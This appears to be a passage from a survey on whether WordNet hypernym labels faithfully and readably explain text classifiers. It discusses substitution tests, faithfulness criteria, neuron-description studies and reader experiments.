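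Removing whole sentences works poorly for hypernyms because a sentence that contains "poodle" may also contain "leash", and the test would no longer isolate the effect of the dog words. Replacing "poodle" with "visitor" changes only one word and keeps the sentence grammatical. The sufficiency test is harder to fix because a document containing only the word "poodle" is unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

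*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns this concern into part of the definition of faithfulness. The paper requires two things, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes, within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change one would expect from the explanation. Validity means that the model was trained to handle the intervention. Deleting words from the input of an ordinary classifier fails this second condition. The researchers, who work at Guide Labs, trained their own language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so a masked word is something it has seen many times. They point out that one can also mask words during fine-tuning. This helps people who are about to train a classifier, but not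 those who have to audit one that already exists. Retraining it with masked words would produce a different classifier.

The poodle classifier fails on agreement. If "dog" were the right description, replacing "poodle" with "corgi" should barely change the score, but it lowers the score by 0.8.

It is less clear whether the swap is valid. "My corgi slept by the door" is ordinary English, and a language model will have seen many sentences like it. But if the labelled documents mentioned only two other breeds, the classifier was never trained to sort texts about corgis, so its answer could be dismissed as extrapolation. This objection is much weaker here than for deleted words, because people will send the classifier documents about corgis but not documents with the nouns missing. A reader of the label "dog" wants to know how the classifier handles breeds like this.

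### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a small example. A model's input has four features, and each of three explanations ranks two of them highest. They also compute infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the explanation's scores predict and the actual change. Here they remove one feature at a time. The table gives their results, rescaled so that the full input has a score of 1.

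| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two. The example has no noise, and the model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

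Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is wrong. An explanation that lists two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and each criterion tests a different reading. Which one to use depends on what the explanation is for.

They illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method related to SHAP divides the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. The notice may divide responsibility fairly, but it is poor advice for the applicant, because correcting either of the other two factors would lower the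 score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed.

Their analysis covers scored and selected features, not word classes, though they think it may extend to other kinds of explanation. How an explanation is read matters even more when it is a hypernym. "Dog" could mean that the predictions on these documents depended on their dog words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words alone would have been enough for the predictions, which sufficiency tests. It could also mean that the classifier responds to dog words in general, which can only be tested by substitution. Most people would surely read it in this last sense, since an explanation meant to cover only "poodle" and "dalmatian" could have listed those two words.

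Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticise a newer kind of explanation on similar grounds. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe another model's internal state in English, and a second one to rebuild the state from the description. The description counts as a success if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that the description only has to contain enough information to identify the state, and could still be wrong about what the state does. The label "dog" passes the deletion test for much the same reason. It identifies which words to delete, but "carnivore" would identify the same words in documents with no other carnivores.

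They prefer tests whose outcome doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. In one of their examples, a language model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin", and a feature associated with Texas was active while it produced the answer. When researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had meant something else, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

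### Substitution tests on language models

A search of research preprints found no study that ran a substitution test on hypernym explanations of a text classifier. TRIPLEX, described earlier, checked that a prediction survived when a hypernym replaced a word, but it didn't try the hypernym's other hyponyms. The closest precedents are tests of labels for parts of a language model.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored best in the original evaluation. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of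 text for other things that activated it.

On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those descriptions. When the researchers paired descriptions with neurons at random as a control, the combined score (F1) was 0, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs, so the descriptions did contain information. But many were too general. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another, and one described as colours responded to violet but not to magenta. The stable words for opinion texts, listed earlier, ran from Monday to Thursday. The hypernym "weekday" would add Friday, which may or may not affect the classifier in the same way.

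Huang and colleagues also explain how the original evaluation could miss such errors. It used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongly activating texts all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if one of the random texts happens to contain "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is

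$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or about one in two hundred. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong for half of what it covers. Deliberately including "2001" reveals the error at once. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was no guide to how well a description did in the new test, though all of them had high scores to begin with, which makes a relationship harder to see.

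A neuron can respond to an input without affecting the model's output. Huang and colleagues copied the activity of neurons from one input to another and found no evidence that the neurons had the role their descriptions suggested. A substitution test on a text classifier avoids this problem if it measures the final prediction.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a sparse autoencoder feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored high for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. About 94% therefore responded to more than half, which is more encouraging than the results for neurons. People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable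 from texts that had activated it, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, so poorly written texts don't explain the failures. The sample excludes rare features and those that stopped responding when their texts were shortened.

This method would be less useful for finding over-generalised hypernyms. Tian and colleagues avoided labels because they wanted to test the features themselves. A language model given 15 texts about poodles and dalmatians will probably generate more texts about those breeds, and the classifier will pass the test. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the instructions in early trials, fewer of the new texts activated the features. They suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general, which is the problem a test of a hypernym should detect.

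Sparse autoencoders have a known problem that resembles the "dog" and "canid" problem in rule classifiers. A general feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a more specific one for algebra is active. Similarly, a "dog" feature could fail to respond to "poodle" even though the model recognises the poodle. This is another reason to look at the classifier's prediction.

The type of test affects which labels look best. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that a test which generates new examples from a label penalises labels that are too broad, because some of the examples will fail. A test which checks a label against known examples penalises labels that are too narrow and can favour slightly broad ones. An analyst who uses only the second kind will tend to choose WordNet hypernyms that are too broad.

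Boggust and colleagues also propose a small formal language for labels. It distinguishes an exact word, all forms of a word, and a field of related words, and it can join alternatives with "or". They found these labels about as accurate as ordinary English ones, and shorter. For the poodle classifier, such a label could be "poodle or dalmatian" instead of the whole field of dogs. When a hypernym fails on new words, listing the words that work is often the simplest correction, and a list of two is easy to read.

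## Whether people find the labels readable

The main argument for hypernyms is that "dog" is easier to read than a list of breeds. Scott and Matwin made a similar claim about their rules but did not ask any readers. Other researchers have since shown hypernym labels to people. Several have asked readers about explanations of text classifiers, but those explanations were mostly made of words or rules.

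### Labels that cover most of a group

Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, studied how people write about women and men in about 16,000 celebrity magazine articles and 284,000 student reviews of computer science professors. They picked out the words that occur unusually often with one gender, grouped words with similar usage, and named each group with a hypernym. The naming step would work the same way on words taken from a classifier, though they had no classifier to explain.

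Their program chooses the senses of all the words in a group together, looking for the combination that lies closest together in WordNet. In a group with "poodle", "dalmatian" should therefore count as the breed, and in a group with "keyboard", "mouse" should count as the computer accessory. The program then collects every hypernym of every word and ranks each hypernym $h$ by its total distance from the chosen senses $S$:

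$$\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{dist}(h, s)$$

The candidate label with the lowest total distance to the words ranks first. For "poodle", "dalmatian" and "leash", the label "dog" is one step from each breed and ten from "leash", a total of 12. "Whole", the lowest common hypernym, is six steps from each breed and five from "leash", a total of 17. "Dog" therefore ranks higher, and one stray word no longer determines the label.

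A label may not fit the whole group of words. For a group from the reviews that contains "teacher", "woman", "lady", "professor", "guy" and "man", the program ranks "man" first, ahead of "adult" and "woman", which is an unfortunate mistake in a study of gender. The top label can also be an odd word for the right idea. The labels for a group of clothing words are "covering", "cloth covering" and "clothing", in that order, and those for a group with "trophy", "win" and "nomination" are "collection", "condition" and "award".

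Groups without nouns get no label. The largest published group from the reviews has 65 words, including "compassionate", "smart" and "likable". Readers would probably most like a summary of these adjectives, since they describe what students think of their professors.

To test the labels, Chang and McKeown showed annotators a label and a word and asked whether the word fell under the label. Some words came from the group and others at random from the rest of the vocabulary. For comparison, they also tried the word at the centre of each group as its label. The table gives the percentage of words that annotators accepted.

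| Label | Words from the group | Words from outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central word | 59.7 | 17.8 | 41.9 |
| First choice | 62.1 | 15.6 | 46.5 |
| Second choice | 54.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| Third choice | 65.3 | 4.4 | 60.9 |
| Fourth choice | 45.2 | 11.1 | 34.1 |

The third choice did best, and it is the basis for Chang and McKeown's conclusion that hypernyms beat the central word. But nobody would have known beforehand to use it. The program's first choice was less than five points better than the central word, and its second and fourth choices were worse. The test used only 45 outside words, so the third choice's advantage over the first amounts to about five words. The result fits the examples, where "clothing" and "award" both come third, but a rule that always takes the third label would need a test on new groups.

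Even with the third choice, annotators rejected about a third of the words that the label was supposed to describe. These were also the easier cases, because Chang and McKeown tested labels for 15 of their 61 groups, chosen from those whose words lay closest together. A better label won't help much if people can't see what a group's words have in common. In a separate test on all the groups, annotators saw four words from a group and one intruder. They identified the intruder 53% of the time for the magazines and 49% for the reviews, compared with 20% for guessing.

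The annotators also agreed only modestly on which words fell under a label, scoring between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two readers of the same label may therefore have different sets of words in mind, even though WordNet gives an exact list.

### Labels near the top of WordNet

Coscia and Endert (2024), in *KnowledgeVIS*, used the lowest common hypernym in a tool for studying BERT and similar language models, all of which are now dated. A user types sentences with a blank, such as "If you want to learn then you need a ___", and the tool groups the words that the model predicts. It measures how similar two words $a$ and $b$ are by the Wu–Palmer formula:

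$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(h)}{\mathrm{depth}(a) + \mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

where $h$ is their lowest common hypernym. With "entity" at depth 1, "dog" and "cat" are at depth 14 and "carnivore" is at depth 12, so their similarity is 24/28, or 0.86.

Coscia and Endert found that grouping words with this formula produced better labels than grouping them by usage. This is expected, since the groups and labels then come from the same hierarchy. But these groups reflect where WordNet places the predictions, so two words that the language model treats alike can end up far apart.

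The labels are still often very broad. "Teacher", predicted for the sentence about learning, and "field", predicted as a place to find a snake, both come under "physical entity". "Better", predicted as an effect of exercise, comes under "abstraction". These two labels are only one step below "entity". In the sentence about exercise, "better" is an adjective, and adjectives have no hypernyms in WordNet, so the program may have read it as a noun.

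Coscia and Endert also treat the labels as evidence of what BERT has learned. When they asked where a snake or a cat is found, most predictions came under "physical entity", and when they asked about a strategy or an idea, most came under "abstraction". This is weak evidence, because a model that predicted "brick" for every question about animals would also get the label "physical entity".

Six language-processing researchers tried the tool and gave their opinions in interviews. One said the grouping worked better than expected. But most of the discoveries they described came from individual words. One researcher completed the saying "A ___ a day keeps the ___ away" with different fruits. Apples and bananas led to predictions such as "gospel" and "wine", while durians, which are less familiar in the West, led to "demons" and "plagues". A broad label could easily have hidden this contrast.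 The interviews covered the tool as a whole and produced no separate score for the labels.

### Letting people rename a label

Kaufman and Levy (2025), in *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis*, named groups of image classes in the same way, but derived the groups from the classifier's mistakes. For each pair of classes, they computed $p_{i,j}$, the average probability that the network gave to class $j$ for pictures of class $i$. If $p_{i,j}$ was above a tiny threshold, they set the distance between the classes to $1 - p_{i,j}$. Classes that the network nearly confuses are therefore close together, and a clustering program joins them step by step into larger groups.

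One advantage of this over grouping by WordNet or word usage is that different networks can produce different groups. Given pictures of 41 kinds of object, the network VGG grouped all the animals together, while MobileNet grouped dogs with land vehicles before grouping them with cats. One could do the same for a text classifier with many classes, but the groups would consist of classes rather than words.

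The labels were less successful. One group contained broccoli, cabbage, an orange, an apple, a courgette, cauliflower, a lemon and a fig, and its lowest common hypernym was "entity". Kaufman and Levy suggest "food" as a better name, and their software lets the user scan all the groups and replace any label.

"Food" is easier to understand than "entity", but it is also a stronger claim. Everything in the group is food, but the network may never have grouped other foods, such as bread or cheese, with these. A person who renames the group is guessing what its members share, and several guesses can fit. A third network, EfficientNet, grouped a Persian cat with a kuvasz, a large white dog. Kaufman and Levy call this group "hairy pets", which has no equivalent in WordNet. If the network grouped the animals by colour, "white pets" would be more accurate, but new pictures would be needed to find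 out.

They scored each network by comparing its labels with a reference hierarchy:

$$\phi(l) = \frac{|S_l \cap U_l|}{|S_l|}$$

Here $S_l$ is the set of terms above class $l$ in the reference hierarchy, excluding the root, and $U_l$ is the set of labels above it in the network's groups. If the reference puts "fruit" and "food" above "apple" and the network's groups put only "fruit" there, the score is 1/2. ResNet averaged 0.89, VGG 0.82, EfficientNet 0.61 and MobileNet 0.52.

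These scores measure how closely a network's groups match human categories. A network that sorted objects by roundness would score badly even if the explanation described it perfectly, so the scores are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. They come from a formula and involve no readers.

### A questionnaire about wording

Reader studies can measure whether people like an explanation, understand it, or can use it to predict what the classifier will do. People may like an explanation without understanding it, or understand it and still be unable to predict the classifier's behavior. For example, someone who understands the label "dog" may expect the classifier to respond to all breeds when it responds to only two.

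del Águila Escobar, Suárez-Figueroa and Fernández-López (2024), in *OBOE*, asked mainly about wording. OBOE is a system that explains a text classifier with rules in ordinary language, such as one that a text may be a book review if "character" is very important in it. It then adds definitions of the words from WordNet. It doesn't replace the words with hypernyms, so the study bears on the use of WordNet in explanations but not on word classes.

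The researchers received 38 responses to an online questionnaire and analysed 36. About 71% of respondents worked in a field related to computer science, although the explanations were meant for people without technical knowledge. Twelve of the sixteen questions were cloze tests, in which the reader fills gaps in a text. In one Spanish example, the gaps were mostly in connecting phrases, such as the words before "text" or between a term and its definition.

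Of the answers, 38.2% matched OBOE's wording, 41.4% were synonyms from the questionnaire, 13.4% were other valid answers, and 6.9% were incorrect. The researchers conclude that the explanations are comprehensible. However, every option on the questionnaire counted as valid, so only answers that respondents wrote themselves could be incorrect. The test shows that people can complete a sentence about a rule, but they could do this without knowing what the rule implies for a new text.

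The other four questions asked which of several wordings people preferred. In three of them, choices split evenly between versions that put the condition first, including 23.1% for OBOE's own, and versions that named the class first and then gave the reason. For presenting a definition, respondents mostly preferred the term first, followed directly by its definition. OBOE's format got one vote, while the two most popular got 12 and 9.

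These results are useful for anyone writing a template, but they measure only liking and reading ease, not whether the content is correct. In the published example about book reviews, OBOE explains "character" with three definitions. Two are about the nature of a thing and the third is about a person's moral qualities. None refers to a person in a story, which is surely what most book reviewers mean. A reader could find every sentence clear and still misunderstand why the word matters.

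The rules may also describe the classifier poorly. OBOE chooses their conditions by how much information a word gives about the target class, and it can use the classifier only to suggest which words to consider. Respondents never had to predict a classification, so the questionnaire could not reveal a mismatch between the rules and the classifier.

### Scores from a language model

A later version of OBOE, described in *Bridging Text and Knowledge* (del Águila Escobar, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues, 2025), does use hypernyms. It extracts short statements from product reviews and news stories, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It adds WordNet synonyms and hypernyms to the subjects and objects, along with information from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It then groups similar terms and uses a language model, Qwen2-7B, to describe each group in two or three sentences.

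Qwen2-7B picks out key phrases, checks them against the terms in the group, and then writes the description. This should make invented facts less likely. Another language model, FLAN-T5-base, which is small and old by current standards, scores each description from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for groups made by hierarchical clustering.

| Texts | Groups | Coherence | Relevance | Coverage |
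|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| BBC news | 44 | 4.0 | 4.04 | 3.51 |
| Reuters news | 44 | 4.0 | 4.10 | 3.40 |

Coherence was 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0 on all three collections, and again when the researchers formed the groups by a different method, so the score can't help anyone choose between two labels. The researchers read the identical scores as confirmation that the explanations are consistent, but a more worrying explanation is that the model gives 4 to almost anything. The researchers mention that some groups mixed unrelated topics and needed a user to correct them, but this had no visible effect on the coherence scores.

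del Águila Escobar and colleagues call such scoring a reliable proxy for human judgement, but they did not compare the scores with ratings from people, and leave targeted human studies to future work. A stronger model would probably give more varied scores, and one could check these against readers on a sample. Even then, a language model is a poor stand-in for the people who need a simple label. It has met words like "placental" and "instrumentality" many times in training, so a term that stops a reader may cause it no difficulty.

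The program classifies texts using numbers that represent the extracted statements, but the descriptions come from a separate grouping of the terms. The researchers say they want to explain how the knowledge in the texts is organised. A high score for a description is therefore about the texts, and readers can learn little from it about how the program would classify a new one.

### Speed, satisfaction and trust

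In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a text classifier and people's reactions to them. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the 10,000 most common words, and it was right 86.3% of the time. They then compared several ways of explaining the classifier, none of which used hypernyms.

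A logistic regression trained to copy the classifier's predictions matched 99% of them, while a decision tree with 20 rules matched 76%. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that weighted words give higher-fidelity explanations than rules. But the classifier is a linear support vector machine, which also adds up weighted words, so a logistic regression should copy it almost perfectly. The gap could be much smaller or even reversed for a classifier that depends on combinations of words.

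For the reader study, they recruited 42 people online and showed them four kinds of explanation:

- The logistic regression gave words that are typical of a class throughout the collection.
- The decision tree gave rules that apply to the whole collection.
- LIME gave the words that mattered in one review.
- Anchors gave a short rule that is meant to be enough for the prediction on one review and others like it.

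The researchers timed participants as they judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without an explanation. Participants also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they trusted most.

| Explanation | Average satisfaction | Trusted most by, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

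The researchers found Anchors the most useful, judging by response times, but only one person trusted it most. This is a good reason not to combine such measures into a single readability score. The satisfaction ratings are also low, and even the best is close to the middle of the scale.

Speed is an ambiguous measure of usefulness, because a person who follows the hint without checking it will answer quickly whether it is right or wrong. The classifier was wrong on about one review in seven, so following the hint would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. The published results don't give the accuracy of the participants' answers.

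The reasons people gave for their trust are more relevant to hypernyms. Cesarini and colleagues found that participants wanted words that made sense for the subject. Some who chose the decision tree said its words were "really related to the movie" or that it sounded like a review. But every text in the collection was a film review, so words about films don't help separate the positive reviews from the negative ones. People apparently trusted an explanation because it matched the subject, even though the subject had no bearing on the classifier's decision.

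A label such as "movie" or "performer" would have the same appeal, and would probably do well in a test of trust even if the classifier relied on words like "awful" and "wonderful", which have no hypernyms. The study can't confirm this, because participants weren't shown such labels. It also didn't test whether participants could predict the classifier's output, since they gave their own opinion of each review.

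### Explanations that make errors convincing

An explanation can also do harm by being persuasive. In *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018) trained a classifier on 178 Swedish news articles, half about politics and half about social issues. Their explanation method removes one word at a time, records how the probability of each class changes, and then lists up to ten of the most important words for each class.

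Twenty-four non-experts judged how well the most important words fitted the two classes. Many words matched what people expected, but some seemed insignificant or belonged with the opposite class. These odd words, such as "quickinfo" in the list for business news, may be among the most valuable for an audit, even though readers might well want to remove them.

Six experts also answered open questions about explanations of individual articles. Three were senior researchers who knew the articles from their own work, and three worked for a Swedish media company. Their answers suggested that an explanation could persuade people that a wrong prediction was right. The group is too small to show how often this happens, although its members could be expected to notice mistakes.

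When the classifier was uncertain, Löfström and colleagues showed the experts the important words but not the predicted class, because seeing the class might influence their decision. The same precaution would suit hypernyms, because a label like "political unit" next to the prediction "politics" seems to confirm it, even if only one ambiguous word in the article produced the label.

### Topics learned from the documents

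Word classes can be learned from the documents instead of taken from a dictionary. HINT, a neural network described in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022), learns topics this way and uses them in its classification. For a film review, it can show that one sentence criticizes the actors' performance and another criticizes an inconsistent plot. Hypernyms of "actor" and "plot" would not show this.

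HINT first calculates the probability that a sentence $x_i$ belongs to topic $t_k$ from its words:

$$P(t_k \mid x_i) = \sum_j P(t_k \mid x_{ij})\,P(x_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where $P(x_{ij} \mid x_i)$ is the weight of word $j$ in the sentence. Suppose a sentence has two words with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their probabilities for the topic "acting" are 0.9 and 0.2. The sentence then has a probability of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$ for that topic. The network links sentences with similar topics and combines them to classify the whole review. The topics therefore affect the result, unlike the hypernyms that ReEx adds after training.

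Yan and colleagues report that people understood HINT's explanations better than those of other interpretable neural classifiers, and that HINT's explanations were also more faithful. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing words with word classes, and the result favours the larger units. But HINT is a different network from the ones it was compared with, so the improvement could come from the topics, the way the network combines sentences, or the layout of the explanation.

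The faithfulness result also calls for caution, because HINT uses attention scores to pick important words, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting such scores without evidence. A reader can understand that a review complains about the plot without being able to predict how the network would classify a review that praises the plot and complains about the acting.

### Asking readers to predict the classifier

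None of these experiments gave one group of readers the original words and another group their hypernym, then asked both to predict the same classifier's output. This would be simple to test with the two invented classifiers from before, one that responds only to "poodle" and "dalmatian" and one that responds to any dog. Each reader would get an explanation and eight short texts, each about a different breed, and say which texts the classifier would assign to pets.

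| What the reader sees and how they take it | Right about the first classifier | Right about the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| "poodle, dalmatian", as a complete list | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| "poodle, dalmatian", as examples of dogs | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Readers who take the two breeds as examples of dogs make the same predictions as readers who see "dog". Printing the original words therefore doesn't guarantee that readers won't over-generalise. How many readers would do this is an open question, but it probably depends on how the explanation introduces the words, since readers would make different predictions if told "only these words" than if told "words such as these".

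A reader sees the same word, "dog", for both classifiers, so satisfaction ratings could not be used to tell them apart. As in a substitution test, the texts have to include breeds that did not contribute to the label.

A third group should see no explanation, because many people would guess that texts about dogs belong to a class called "pets" and would do well on the second classifier without help. The value of a label is how much it improves predictions over that group's, and for the first classifier this could easily be zero or negative. Asking readers how confident they are would also help, because confident wrong predictions are the kind of harm that the Swedish experts' answers suggested.
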